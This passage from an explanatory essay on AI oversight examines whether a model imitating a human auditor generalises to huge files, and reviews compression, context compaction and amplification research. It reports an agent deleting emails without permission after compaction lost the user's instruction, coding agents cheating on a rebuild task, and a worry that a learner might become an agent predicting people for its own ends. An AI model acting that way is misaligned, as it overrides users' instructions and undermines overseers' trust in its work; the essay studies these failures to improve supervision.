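and excludes or penalises hypotheses that take too much computation. Such a learner can usually settle on exact imitation only if a brain is among the hypotheses it can represent. Kosoy thinks that neural networks have been too small for this. As they grow, they approach a stage at which a brain-like hypothesis is within reach but starts with a very low probability, because a brain takes so many bits to describe.

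Enough data can make up for a low starting probability, but the amount needed may be large. Suppose the auditor's real way of adding takes 1,000 more bits to describe than plain addition, so it starts out 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely. It can catch up only on questions where the auditor sometimes slips, because its advantage is that it predicts those slips, which plain addition treats as chance. If this improves its predictions by an average of a tenth of a bit per file, it needs 10,000 files to catch up. If its description is a billion bits longer instead of 1,000, it needs 10 billion files.

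Kosoy worries most about which hypothesis would be selected instead of a direct description of a human brain. Human brains are complicated but not random, so a learner that understood evolution and the rest of the world could work out a good deal about how people think. A hypothesis of this kind might be much shorter than the direct description. Kosoy argues that it would probably be an agent that predicts people for its own reasons.

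Critics of the argument noted that it was much easier to get language models of the time to solve a hard problem by having them imitate a person solving it than by making the solution necessary for predicting a person. One critic also doubted that description length was the right measure, because a learner has limited time to run whatever it learns. Kosoy still expected the change to come, but could not say what level of ability would bring it about.

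In an audit, a model could learn the auditor's habits without reproducing the auditor's whole brain, so the brain may be the wrong thing to compare. If the model has already read a great deal of human writing, a rule such as "watch for bills just below the limit" may add very little to what it knows. But this does not settle whether the model learns "at least two" or "at least half", since the two rules are about equally short.

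### How an imitator can beat the people it copies

A model whose inductive bias differs from the auditor's will not necessarily do worse. Tom Cunningham's *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) describes a formal model in which each question has p features, each coded as +1 or −1, and the true answer is a weighted sum of them:

a = q₁w₁ + q₂w₂ + … + qₚwₚ

Nobody observes the weights, so a person estimates them from the true answers to some questions, starting from a prior belief that each weight is probably close to zero. The person then writes down some answers, and a computer uses them to estimate the person's weights in the same way.

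If one person writes down everything they observed and the computer has the same prior, the two reach the same estimates and agree on every question, including new ones. The optimist is right in this case, but only because Cunningham assumes that the person and the computer share an inductive bias. Every question in Cunningham's model also has the same p features, so the model can't represent a question with more of them, such as one that adds a fifth invoice. If the person writes down only some of their observations, the computer generally does worse than the person on questions outside the record.

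With two people, the computer can outperform both. To put numbers on Cunningham's example, suppose the overcharge on a new supplier's invoice depends on which documents come with it.

| Documents | True overcharge | Who has seen such invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase order and delivery note | $0 | Both auditors |
| Delivery note only | $400 | Auditor A |
| Purchase order only | $200 | Auditor B |
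| Neither | $600 | Nobody |

Under Cunningham's formulas, auditor A guesses $200 for an invoice with neither document, and auditor B guesses $100. Auditor A has never seen an invoice without a delivery note, so A can't separate the effect of the note from the effect of the supplier being new. Auditor B has the same problem with purchase orders. The computer has both sets of records, which can be used to calculate all three weights, and these give $600.

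Cunningham calls this interpolation, and it is one of five ways an imitator can beat people. It improves the answer, but neither auditor knew enough to reason this way. It works only if the effects of the two documents add together. If invoices with neither document came from a different kind of fraud, the computer could be badly wrong.

A model that only removes noise stays much closer to the person it imitates. If an auditor totals similar files many times and occasionally makes a mistake, a model that learns the typical answer will make mistakes less often. We could fairly describe its answers as the auditor's on a good day. With several auditors, averaging their answers may produce a verdict that none of them holds. Averaging also will not remove a mistake that everyone makes, such as leaving out the sales tax.

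People tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the likely answer to each question will sound like a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on insects. Cunningham warns that it will also sound like an astrologer on astrology. Each answer may follow some real person's reasoning. But some files require a tax lawyer, an engineer and an auditor to reason together, and the training data may contain no example of that.

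A model may also have better priors than people and so find patterns in their records that they missed. Cunningham imagines a language model trained on astronomical observations. If someone asks it where Venus will be on 16 June, it should answer as the astronomers of the time would. But if someone has it complete a record of where observers saw Venus on that date, it may give the true position. The same model can therefore give the human answer or a better one that does not depend on how the astronomers reasoned, depending on the wording of the prompt.

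The last mechanism, tacit knowledge, relies on people's ability to recognise things they can't describe or produce. A model that had learned an auditor's sense of what looks suspicious could use that sense to search millions of combinations of invoices for the one that scores highest. Cunningham cites a similar case in which researchers trained a model on people's ratings of summaries, and people then preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. He adds that the human writers may not have been aiming for the same thing as the raters. A search also tends to end at unusual inputs, where the model's copy of the human standard is least reliable.

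To answer a question about the whole file, the model would have to rely heavily on interpolation and its own priors, because no person has answered a similar question. These two mechanisms preserve the least of people's reasoning.

### Right answers, human answers and human reasoning

Many tests of AI take people's answers as the truth, as Cunningham points out, so a model that was right where people were wrong would lose marks. It helps to distinguish whether a model's answer is correct, whether it matches what the person would say, and whether the model reached it by steps like the person's.

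If four invoices come to $1,000 before an 8% sales tax, the correct total is $1,080, but an auditor who forgets the tax gets $1,000. A model trained to imitate that auditor could get $1,000 by adding up the invoices and leaving out the tax, or by looking up the auditor's earlier answer for the same file. Both methods give the auditor's answer, but only the first could be used on a larger file. Since nobody has the auditor's answer for the large file, anyone who expects the model to match the auditor there needs evidence that it reaches its answers the way the auditor does.

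The best evidence about human-like answers comes from Centaur, the model of human choices that remembers digits better than people do. Binz and colleagues trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B further on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Only the people's responses counted towards the loss. The researchers held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment for testing, then tried Centaur on experiments that differed from the training data. One replaced a story about spaceships with a story about magic carpets. Another offered three options, which no comparable experiment in the training data had done. A third used logic questions based on the American law school admission test, although the training data contained no logical reasoning.

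The table converts the average losses into probabilities. For example, a model that always gave the person's actual choice a probability of 64% would have an average loss of 0.44.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without extra training | Psychologists' specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions | 19% | 15% | No comparison |

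The test with a third option is the closest of these to a test on larger inputs, and Centaur did well on it. But Centaur had already been trained on experiments with both fewer and more than three options. Showing that its behaviour carries over to larger inputs would require a test on inputs larger than any in its training data.

Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur on its own earlier choices, with no human choices to keep it on track. In one of these simulations, which used economic games, it correctly predicted the moves of human players 64% of the time and those of an artificial player with matching statistics 35% of the time. The people in the original study had shown the same pattern, so the low score on the artificial player is a good sign that Centaur behaves as people do. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) also tested Centaur on its own choices and reached a less favourable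 conclusion.

Other critics doubt that Centaur's process resembles a person's. A team at Zhejiang University deleted the instructions from the experiments and kept only the description of the procedure, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human*. A person without the instructions should be lost. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reported that the team concluded Centaur had learned statistical shortcuts instead of responding to what the questions meant. For example, if people often repeat their last choice, a model can predict many choices without knowing what they are about. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads away from a theory of the mind and towards a model of behaviour that leaves out cognition.

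*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur in place of volunteers and got a more favourable result. AI agents developed psychological theories from experiments with 25 simulated participants each. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people, and they report that such theories can generalise to humans. Centaur's choices therefore contain information about people, but it may still have reached them by a shortcut.

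Researchers could easily adapt the Zhejiang test to the auditor by hiding the amounts on the invoices and checking whether the model still predicts the verdicts. If it does, perhaps because the auditor nearly always says "fine", its success on files of four invoices is no reason to trust it on a file of four million.

### A human score from an inhuman mistake

A model can match people's scores on a memory test for entirely different reasons. In the n-back task, letters appear one at a time, and the participant says whether each is the same as the letter n steps earlier. People's performance typically drops sharply by n = 3. In *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, Gong, Wan and Wang (2024) gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, 50 sequences of 24 letters at each of three values of n. Its performance fell in much the same way, and they concluded that its working memory limit was about three,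 strikingly similar to a person's.

Hu and Lewis (2025), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, used the same sequences but had the models name the earlier letter they were comparing with the current one. This reveals more than the answer itself, since only 8 of the 24 letters are matches and a model that always answered "different" would be right 67% of the time. Under 2-back instructions, a weak model, Qwen 1.5 14B, named the right letter only 9% of the time. It almost always named the letter immediately before, so it was doing the 1-back task from the beginning rather than running out of memory.

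Middling models, including GPT-3.5, tended to start on the right task and then drift to another as their mistakes accumulated. The researchers confirmed this with Gemma 2 27B by planting 1-back answers in its record of the conversation. The more 1-back answers they planted, the more the model favoured 1-back for the remaining letters. Such drift would be a serious problem in a long audit, where the model would spend most of the job reading its own earlier notes.

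Llama 3.1 70B, the strongest model in the study, named the right letter 93% of the time at 3-back and 57% at 10-back. Worked examples of every level up to 10 raised its 10-back score to 72%. These models are old, so their scores don't show the limits of current ones. But anyone who had seen only GPT-3.5's original results could easily have thought that imitating human text had given it a memory like a person's.

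### When the problem grows

A short input can still pose a hard problem, as the sentence about the rat showed. In *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) distinguish length generalisation, or handling longer inputs than those in training, from complexity generalisation, or handling problems that need more reasoning steps or a more intricate solution. For example, tracing a fraud through six companies may take more reasoning than checking a million signatures, even if the fraud involves only twelve invoices.

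Samiei and colleagues argue that more data alone cannot produce complexity generalisation, because someone can always pose a problem harder than the hardest training example. The learner also needs a suitable inductive bias, just as it did for the fifth invoice. They note that a language model can multiply large numbers by writing a program and running it. A model that did this with the large file would get the total right, but by a method the auditor never demonstrated.

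Petty, Hu and colleagues, in *RELIC*, a study published in July 2026, measured what models do as a problem grows. They gave eight language models the grammar of an invented language and a string of symbols, and asked whether the grammar could produce the string. A typical rule lets one symbol turn into two others, so answering means finding a sequence of rules that builds the whole string. The researchers generated 200 grammars, each with fewer than 500 rules of this branching kind, and strings of up to 50 symbols. The work that standard methods need is proportional to

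(number of rules) × (length of string)³

so a string of 40 symbols takes 64 times as much work as a string of 10.

Most of the models did well with small grammars and short strings. The best, OpenAI's o3, was right 70% of the time over the whole test, where guessing would give 50%. With the largest grammars, every model was at or below chance. Training two of the smaller models on examples of the task made no significant difference, so they probably weren't failing just because the task was unfamiliar.

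The researchers could read the written reasoning of three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. These models often worked through the rules on short strings, but on longer ones they increasingly guessed from irrelevant features, such as the string's length. The amount of reasoning should have risen steeply as the strings got longer, but it peaked at around a tenth of the permitted maximum and then fell. OpenAI hides the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but its length peaked and fell in the same way.

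In April and May 2025, Petty and colleagues tested OpenAI models that could describe a method that works at any size. The models followed it on small problems but stopped on larger ones, even though they had plenty of room left to continue. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the sizes at which these models stopped are not current limits, but the result still counts against the premise that a procedure works on a file of any size.

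An auditor given a file too big to handle might well start guessing. If "as the auditor would reason" means how the auditor would respond to that overload, then a model that starts guessing when the file gets too big is imitating the auditor faithfully. But most auditors would at least mention that they were guessing.

Among problems that people can finish, models and people seem to find the same ones hard. The McGovern Institute's *The cost of thinking* describes a study from November 2025 in which Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models seven types of problem. The longer a problem took people, the more text the models generated while working on it. Arithmetic took the least effort for both, and puzzles about transforming coloured grids took the most. The researchers caution that similar effort doesn't mean the models work as a brain does.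 It also doesn't show whether the parallel continues past the point where people give up, and the falling effort in *RELIC* suggests it may not.

### Thinking aloud

Researchers can study process more directly by comparing what people and models say as they work. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, wrote 30 problems that need no special expertise and collected 1,346 recordings of people solving them aloud. They compared these with 450 written traces from 15 models on the same problems, and studied a wider collection of 192,212 model traces. GPT-4.1 marked where each trace showed any of 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a step or working backwards from a goal.

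In one problem, a close friend is attentive in person but takes a day or two to answer texts. One participant and one model, Olmo 3 7B, both concluded that the two friends had different communication styles. The participant reached this conclusion partly by recognising that quick replies made them feel reassured. The model used more than twice as many words and analysed the situation from the outside, as a problem a user had described. Anyone who compared only the diagnoses would have called the model human-like.

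The study's first version had 171,485 model traces but only 54 human ones. Based on that version, The Decoder reported that people used more abstraction and monitored their own thinking more than models did. The finding about abstraction reversed in a later version with a larger human sample. After an adjustment for length, 25 of the 28 elements, including abstraction, were more common in the models' traces. The two more common in people's traces were awareness of the situation and awareness of their own knowledge and abilities.

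Some of the results are encouraging. Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces, and largely the same elements went with correct answers for both people and models. But the problems may require these elements of anyone who solves them. Li and colleagues also turned the order of steps in successful traces into written instructions. These raised the accuracy of the strongest group of models by 9.7 percentage points on loosely defined problems, while the weakest group got slightly worse overall. Training had evidently given the stronger models more than one way to proceed, including a better one than they normally used, and the prompt affected which one they followed.

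People and models differed most when they were wrong. After adjusting for length, people's traces scored 1.81 for logical coherence on a scale from 0 to 2 when the answer was right and 1.02 when it was wrong. The gap for models was 0.18. When a problem was vague, people considered their goals and their own limits more, while models considered them less. Models also checked their work much less on vague problems, perhaps because their training had rewarded checking mainly where an answer could be verified.

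The comparison is limited because people leave familiar steps unsaid when they think aloud, a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer, and all thirty problems were small enough for people to attempt unaided. But if these traces are a guide, a model that stops following an auditor's procedure two hundred invoices into a file may still sound like an auditor to the end, while an auditor who got confused at the same point would probably sound confused.

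## Compressing a large input into something a person can judge

If we can't trust a model to treat four million invoices the way the auditor treats four, we could shrink the file until the auditor can judge it. Company directors already work like this when they read a two-page report instead of the accounts. But someone has to decide what goes in the report, and that choice may determine the directors' verdict before they read it.

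### Training a code that nobody can read

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a version in which the compressed form doesn't have to be readable. He imagined an AI system that runs for months and must store what it observes, perhaps in a form no person would understand. An earlier sketch, Arbital's *Learning representations*, required the person supervising the system to understand the stored form and the reasons for choosing it. Under the later proposal, the person sees only ordinary inputs and outputs, and training searches for the stored forms that lead to the results the person approves of most.

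The system has an encoder E, which turns an input x into a code z, and a decoder D, which turns the code back into something readable. Training them on the auditor's files would go like this:

1. Take an input x that the auditor can read, such as a file of four invoices.
2. Compress it into a code z = E(x), which must not exceed a fixed size.
3. Turn the code back into invoices, x′ = D(z).
4. Ask the auditor how well x′ reproduces x. The answers define a loss, L(x, D(E(x))).
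5. Adjust E and D together to reduce the loss.

The encoder and decoder learn to discard details that don't matter to the auditor. If the auditor doesn't care about typefaces, the code can omit them and the decoder can print every invoice in the same typeface.

A long-running system also has to work on its codes without unpacking them every time. Suppose the auditor knows how to convert a page of invoices from dollars to euros. Call this skill F. The system needs a function f that does the same thing to codes, and the auditor can teach it in two ways. To produce a demonstration, the system decodes z, the auditor converts the result, and the encoder compresses it again:

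E(F(D(z)))

This is the code that f should have produced, so f can learn by imitation. Alternatively, f makes its own attempt, and the auditor grades it by looking at decoded versions of the code before and after:

L(D(z), D(f(z)))

Here L is an approval score between 0 and 1 that training is meant to raise. The auditor never looks at a code in either case. Christiano argued that the supervisor can therefore give the same feedback as if they could read the codes.

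That is right as long as the decoder shows the auditor what the code contains. A decoder that filled gaps with plausible details would lead the auditor to approve invoices that never existed. Step 4 is meant to catch this, but it works only if the auditor can make the comparison.

### What has to survive the translation

An audit doesn't need a good reconstruction for its own sake. Let J*(x) be the target judgement on the full input, and let J be the judgement the person reaches from the decoded summary. The compression works for a given question if

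J(D(E(x))) = J*(x)

A summary can meet this condition while leaving out nearly all of the input. A slip of paper with the correct total is enough to answer the question about the total, though it reproduces none of the invoices. But a reconstruction that gets all but one of the 4,194,304 invoices exactly right can still fail if its one mistake is a wrong digit in the repeated invoice number.

The condition also doesn't specify which reading of "as the auditor would reason" J* stands for. And if the system performs many operations on a code, every one of them has to preserve the judgement. If each operation has an independent 99.9% chance of preserving it, the chance that a thousand operations all do is only 37%.

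Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built a similar pair of functions for a different purpose in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one language model to describe an activation (a list of numbers inside a working model) in English, and a second to recover the numbers from the description alone. This reverses Christiano's arrangement, because people can read the code, which is the description, but not the input. The training score measures how well the second model recovers the numbers, but Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the descriptions also became more informative.

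A high score doesn't guarantee that a description explains the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a description could allow perfect recovery even if it is unreadable or its meaning is unrelated to the activation. The designers therefore had to start from sensible descriptions and penalise drift away from fluent English.

Later results are mixed. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers asked a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to report facts such as the age group of a blog's author or the period in which someone wrote a book. For almost all of 32 ways of asking the question, the model did better from descriptions of four to eight of its activations than from the document itself. But another group found that a measure of the descriptions' plausibility fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. It seems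 one has to test separately each time whether a good reconstruction carries the right judgement.

### Codes made of codes

Making a compact code readable usually makes it longer. A single symbol might stand for an idea that takes many paragraphs to explain in English, and if those paragraphs use other compact symbols, the explanation keeps growing. Christiano proposed building the codes in levels to address this.

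The lowest level, S, consists of snippets of English that a person can read and understand in five seconds. A message is a snippet together with any other messages it refers to. For example, a message could be the snippet "these invoices come from one supplier" together with the invoices. A message may contain at most 1,000 snippets, including those in nested messages.

The person first trains an agent, A, to work with single snippets. The person can then handle whole messages by delegating to many copies of A, a step called amplification. Together, the person and the copies train an encoder that compresses each message into one symbol of a richer code, S⁺, and a smarter agent, A⁺, that works with those symbols directly. By delegating to copies of A⁺, the person can handle messages of up to 1,000 symbols of S⁺. They compress these messages into a third code, S⁺⁺, and so on.

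| One symbol of | Can unpack into | Time to read it all |
|---|---|---|
| S | 1 snippet | 5 seconds |
| S⁺ | 1,000 snippets | 83 minutes |
| S⁺⁺ | 1,000,000 snippets | 35 weeks of full-time work |
| The next code | 1,000,000,000 snippets | Nearly 700 working years |

At one snippet per invoice, the auditor's whole file would fit into five symbols of S⁺⁺. Nobody could read the unpacked version, but the scheme doesn't require it, because the team that supervises each level works with the level just below it. Christiano claimed only that incomprehensible codes posed no philosophical obstacle to supervision by approval, not that any of this was practical.

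### Who grades a file that nobody can read?

The auditor wants a summary because they can't read the file, but training the encoder requires them to compare the file with its reconstruction. Examining the summary more closely doesn't solve this problem. *Beyond Compaction* (2026), which concerns summaries that AI agents make of their own work, observes that errors can't be detected from the compressed text alone.

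The hierarchy removes part of the circularity. The grader is now the auditor with many helpers, each of whom compares four invoices with their counterparts in the reconstruction and reports any difference. Other helpers combine the reports. Together they can check every invoice, although no one reads more than a tiny part of the file. This would be a good answer if the only question were whether the reconstruction is accurate.

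But an encoder with a size limit has to leave things out, so the helpers must also judge which omissions matter. Suppose a helper gets four invoices, one of them from the supplier with sixty scattered bills just below the $10,000 limit, and the summary "four bills from regular suppliers, all signed, $31,200 in total". The summary is true, and a single bill for $9,900 is not unusual, so the helper approves. If sixty helpers do the same, the summaries no longer show the pattern, even though each helper has correctly applied the auditor's standards for a file of four.

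We could tell the helpers to record every bill near the limit, but we would only know to do that if we already suspected this kind of fraud. We could also let the people at the top have questions checked against the original invoices. That would help a great deal, but the answer would then come from the invoices rather than the summary, and someone would still have to think of the question.

The hierarchy can also pass a blind spot upwards. The auditor who always forgets the sales tax will train an agent that leaves it out, and the two together will approve a code that has no place for it. So the hierarchy avoids the impossible task of reading the whole file, but only by assuming that people can tell what matters from small pieces.

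### Concepts the person has never met

Unfamiliar concepts, as well as length, can keep a person from grading an input. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Steven Byrnes considers an AI system that consults a learned imitation of its human supervisor before acting. The system might consider billions of plans, so a real supervisor would be far too slow. Suppose the system is inventing new nanotechnology, and one of its plans is to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up to stand for a concept that no human has. The imitation can't evaluate the plan because the person it imitates doesn't know what the words mean.

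One reader replied that the system didn't start with the concept either. If the phrase is nonsense, the imagined supervisor should reject the plan. If it isn't, the system must have built the concept from others, which are hopefully closer to ones that people understand. It could then explain the new concept in terms of those, and explain those in turn if necessary.

Sometimes this clearly works. An auditor who has never heard of reverse factoring may be baffled by the invoices it produces. But if someone explains that a bank pays the supplier early and the company repays the bank later, the auditor can follow, because they already know what banks, suppliers and repayments are. Within a minute they may ask the right question, which is whether this is a loan that the company hasn't reported as one.

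The reply is weaker for concepts many steps removed from anything familiar. If each concept takes ten others to explain, for six levels, the full explanation could contain a million familiar terms. Many would be repeats, so a glossary that defined each term once might be much shorter. But reading it would be a course of study, and the person who finished it might no longer judge as they did at the start. A simulated person with plenty of time could do the reading instead, but they would change too.

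Some concepts may have no short definition. A model that had read every invoice might learn a concept of what is normal for a supplier that consists of thousands of slight regularities. The most accurate explanation of that concept could be nearly as long as the invoices themselves. Any short explanation ("the bills arrive on unusual days") would leave out most of what the model relies on, so the auditor would be approving the explanation rather than the concept.

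A supervisor could understand every term in a plan and still be unable to judge it, just as someone can know every word in the sentence about the rat and still not follow it. The reader's reply to Byrnes shows how a new concept could reach the supervisor, but not that the supervisor would know what to think of it.

### Why a short summary can't settle the duplicates

Some judgements can't be made from a short summary, even with a perfect grader and only familiar concepts. Suppose the auditor summarises the first file, throws it away, and then receives a second file and has to say whether any invoice number appears in both. The following argument shows how long the summary has to be.

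1. Suppose that two different sets of invoice numbers, A and B, of the same size, would lead to the same summary.
2. Since the sets differ, there is some number v that is in A but not in B.
3. Let the second file contain just one invoice, with the number v.
4. The correct answer is "yes" if the first file was A and "no" if it was B.
5. The auditor has the same summary and the same second file in both cases. They therefore give the same answer in both, and in one of them it is wrong.

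An auditor who is always right must therefore have a different summary for every possible set. A summary of b bits can take at most 2ᵇ forms. If there are U possible invoice numbers and the file contains N different ones, there are at least (U/N)ᴺ possible sets, so

b ≥ N × log₂(U/N)

With 2²² invoices and 2³² possible numbers, about 4.3 billion, that comes to ten bits per invoice, or 41,943,040 bits. Written in ordinary digits, the summary would be about 12.6 million digits long, and reading it at two digits a second would take about 1,750 hours. The proof assumes nothing about how the summariser or the reader works, so this limit applies however clever they are.

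Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, give the same argument for a list of software packages that is later checked against a list of packages with known security flaws. They also show that tolerating a few errors doesn't help much. A Bloom filter, a compact way to store a set of numbers, never misses a number it has stored but sometimes reports one it hasn't. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it needs about 9.6 bits per invoice, only slightly fewer than the ten above. At that rate, a second file of 500 invoices that match none of the stored ones would have a 99% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

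Someone who could see a whole file at once would need only one bit, "yes" or "no", to record whether it contains duplicates. But a reader with a small memory has to summarise as they go. Halfway through the large file, their notes on the first half must be detailed enough to tell whether there are duplicates, whatever the second half contains. Those notes take at least 23 million bits by the same formula.

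With a running total, by contrast, collisions are harmless. Many different sets of invoices have the same total, but adding the same second file to any of them gives the same final figure. If no invoice exceeds a million dollars, fifteen digits are enough to record the total of the whole file to the cent. In general, a summary is safe for a question if any two inputs with the same summary would get the same answer, whatever input follows.

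Short notes are sometimes enough to judge whether a supplier is suspicious. If the auditor's rule is to flag any supplier with at least two bills just below $10,000, the notes need only record whether each supplier has sent none, one, or more such bills, which keeps the list manageable. But the auditor has to know the rule before reading the first invoice. *KVMem* (2026) points out that a summariser chooses what to keep before anyone knows the next question, so a detail that looks unimportant at the time can turn out to be essential.

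Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, try to put a price on this. They first show that a summary of B bits must lead to errors at a rate of at least

(H − B − 1) / log₂(number of possible answers)

where H is how uncertain the answer is before anyone reads the summary, in bits. If the answer is one of 2²⁰ equally likely serial numbers and the summary has nine bits, the reader will be wrong at least half the time. For yes-or-no questions the formula never rises above zero, so it tells us nothing about duplicates.

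Colaco and Lahjouji then estimate that not knowing the question in advance adds as many bits as it would take to specify the question. This can't be right in general. Specifying one invoice number out of 2³² takes 32 bits, and an auditor who knew which number to look for could record the answer in one bit. The estimate therefore implies that an auditor who didn't know the number would need 33 bits, but that auditor would need at least 41,943,040.

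### What summaries lose in practice

We have plenty of evidence about real summaries from AI agents. When an agent's record of its work approaches the limit of its context window, the software usually has a model summarise the record, and the agent continues from the summary alone. Engineers call this context compaction. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), it shortens the text by 90–99%. What it keeps varies from run to run, more so as the record gets longer.

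Tirmazi and colleagues tested the duplicates problem almost directly. They had Claude Opus 4.8 compact a list of 15,000 web addresses and told it that it would later be asked only whether particular addresses were on the list. They then tested it on 200 addresses, half of which were on the list. Its error rates across three runs were 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5%, no better than guessing. A Bloom filter the same size as the compacted list would have been wrong about a third of the time, and the model was wrong only 2% of the time when it could see the full list.

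The model had described the kinds of addresses on the list: many imitation bank and payment pages, some genealogy, and a surprising amount about hockey and Montreal. An auditor asked to summarize a huge file would probably do much the same, and the summary would be useful for many purposes, but not for finding a duplicate. This was one product tested on one kind of list. A model that could build a Bloom filter with a separate tool might do far better, though no method could have done very well at about one bit per address.

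It helps to know when a summary has left something out. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a test in which 2,000 facts about drugs were compressed to about a thirty-seventh of their length. When asked about 20 of them, Claude answered 8 correctly and reported that it had lost the other 12. Some of the 8 may have come from what it already knew, since the summary had room for only about one and a half characters per fact.

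Summaries of books fail in a worse way, by adding things the book doesn't support. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), such additions made up 95% of the faithfulness errors, and distortions of the book's content made up the other 5%. An agent that continues from its own summary can't tell an addition from a fact. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) explains that the agent treats everything in the summary as established at every later step, whether or not it happened.

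Repeated summarizing loses more, since each new summary starts from the last one. Colaco and Lahjouji predict that an agent's errors will grow faster than the number of summaries, while a system that can look up the original text should stay about as accurate. The losses are also uneven. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) found that after three rounds, agents retained 62.0% of general knowledge but only 36.3% of corrections to how they did things.

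Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found the same imbalance in coding agents. One task was to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules that prohibited copying the original, using the internet, and wrapping the original in new code. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of these rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, although the models were instructed to keep constraints when summarizing. Among models from early 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

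For the two models with the largest context windows, forcing earlier and more frequent summaries made no measurable difference to how well they did the tasks, so anyone looking only at the scores would have thought that nothing important was missing. The agents could recover most facts about the work by rereading their own files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. (The lost rules didn't explain the cheating that occurred, which began before the first summary.)

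In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues compared different kinds of instruction from users:

| Kind of instruction | Share lost in the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

They suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, which isn't quite the same as what it needs to continue correctly. If so, a summary could lose an auditor's way of judging. For example, it could keep all the evidence against a supplier but omit the instruction "Don't accuse a supplier on the strength of a single document," which the auditor would have applied to that evidence.

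Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, showed how such a loss changes what an agent does. They asked an agent to look through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to delete any until told. In 100 sessions, it never deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, when the user said only something like "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. These were 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary left out the instruction to wait, and 2 of the 25 where the summary included it. When the user repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

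In a wider test with 15 instructions, the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. On one set of records, the summaries kept about 90% when the record was 10,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and less as the record grew to 100,000. The summaries stayed about the same length, so there was less room for each instruction as the amount of other material grew. Most of the models were small or openly available, and the larger systems companies now use may do better.

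Compression doesn't cause every failure on a large input, because sometimes the model can't do the task even with the full input. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tested a compacting agent built on GPT-5. It scored 70.5 on questions that depended on a few documents out of a thousand, and 0.1 on questions that required comparing nearly every pair of entries in a list. But GPT-5 also scored 0.1 on the list questions when given the whole list. When it could write programs to search the list and call other models on parts of it, it scored 58.

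Wang and colleagues found that fewer instructions were lost when a separate program picked out the user's constraints and attached them to the summary word for word. This raised retention above 90%. The method works because the designers knew beforehand that constraints would matter and could describe how to recognize them. An auditor could preserve invoice numbers or bills just below $10,000 in the same way, but not traces of a kind of fraud nobody has thought of yet.

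## Dividing a large input among many small judgements

Any summary leaves things out before the reader knows what will matter. We could instead keep the whole file and divide it among many auditors, each of whom looks at no more than four things. Few companies could hire that many auditors, so Christiano's proposal, amplification, replaces nearly all of them with a model that has learned from one auditor.

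### Amplification and distillation

Christiano gives an example in *Capability amplification* (2019). Someone asks a model whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, and the model can't answer. A person then asks the model some easier questions and learns that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. The person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. The model could supply both facts but couldn't use them to answer the original question by itself.

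*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a person who answers questions with access to a model M. Training M to imitate Amp(M), a step researchers call distillation, teaches M to directly answer the harder questions that the person needed its help to answer. The person then has a better assistant and can answer still harder questions, so researchers can repeat the process for as long as it keeps helping.

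Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this into a training procedure with four processes that run side by side:

1. A person, H, gets a question, asks the model X several subquestions, and uses its replies to write an answer.
2. Another model, H′, learns to imitate H's decisions about what to ask and how to combine the replies.
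3. H′ and X answer many more questions together, which saves the person's time.
4. X learns to give those answers in one step.

At first X answers at random, so it can learn only what the person can answer without help. For the auditor, that means files of four invoices. Once X can judge those, the auditor can judge 16 invoices by having X judge four groups of four and combining the verdicts. X then learns to judge 16 at once, which lets the auditor judge 64. By the eleventh round the auditor can judge 4,194,304 invoices without looking at more than four invoices or verdicts at a time.

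Amplification provides a training target for files too large for anyone to read, which plain imitation lacked. But the auditor's demonstrations on invoices aren't enough to produce that target, because combining four verdicts is a different task from judging four invoices. Christiano and colleagues note that the training questions have to cover every kind of subquestion that comes up.

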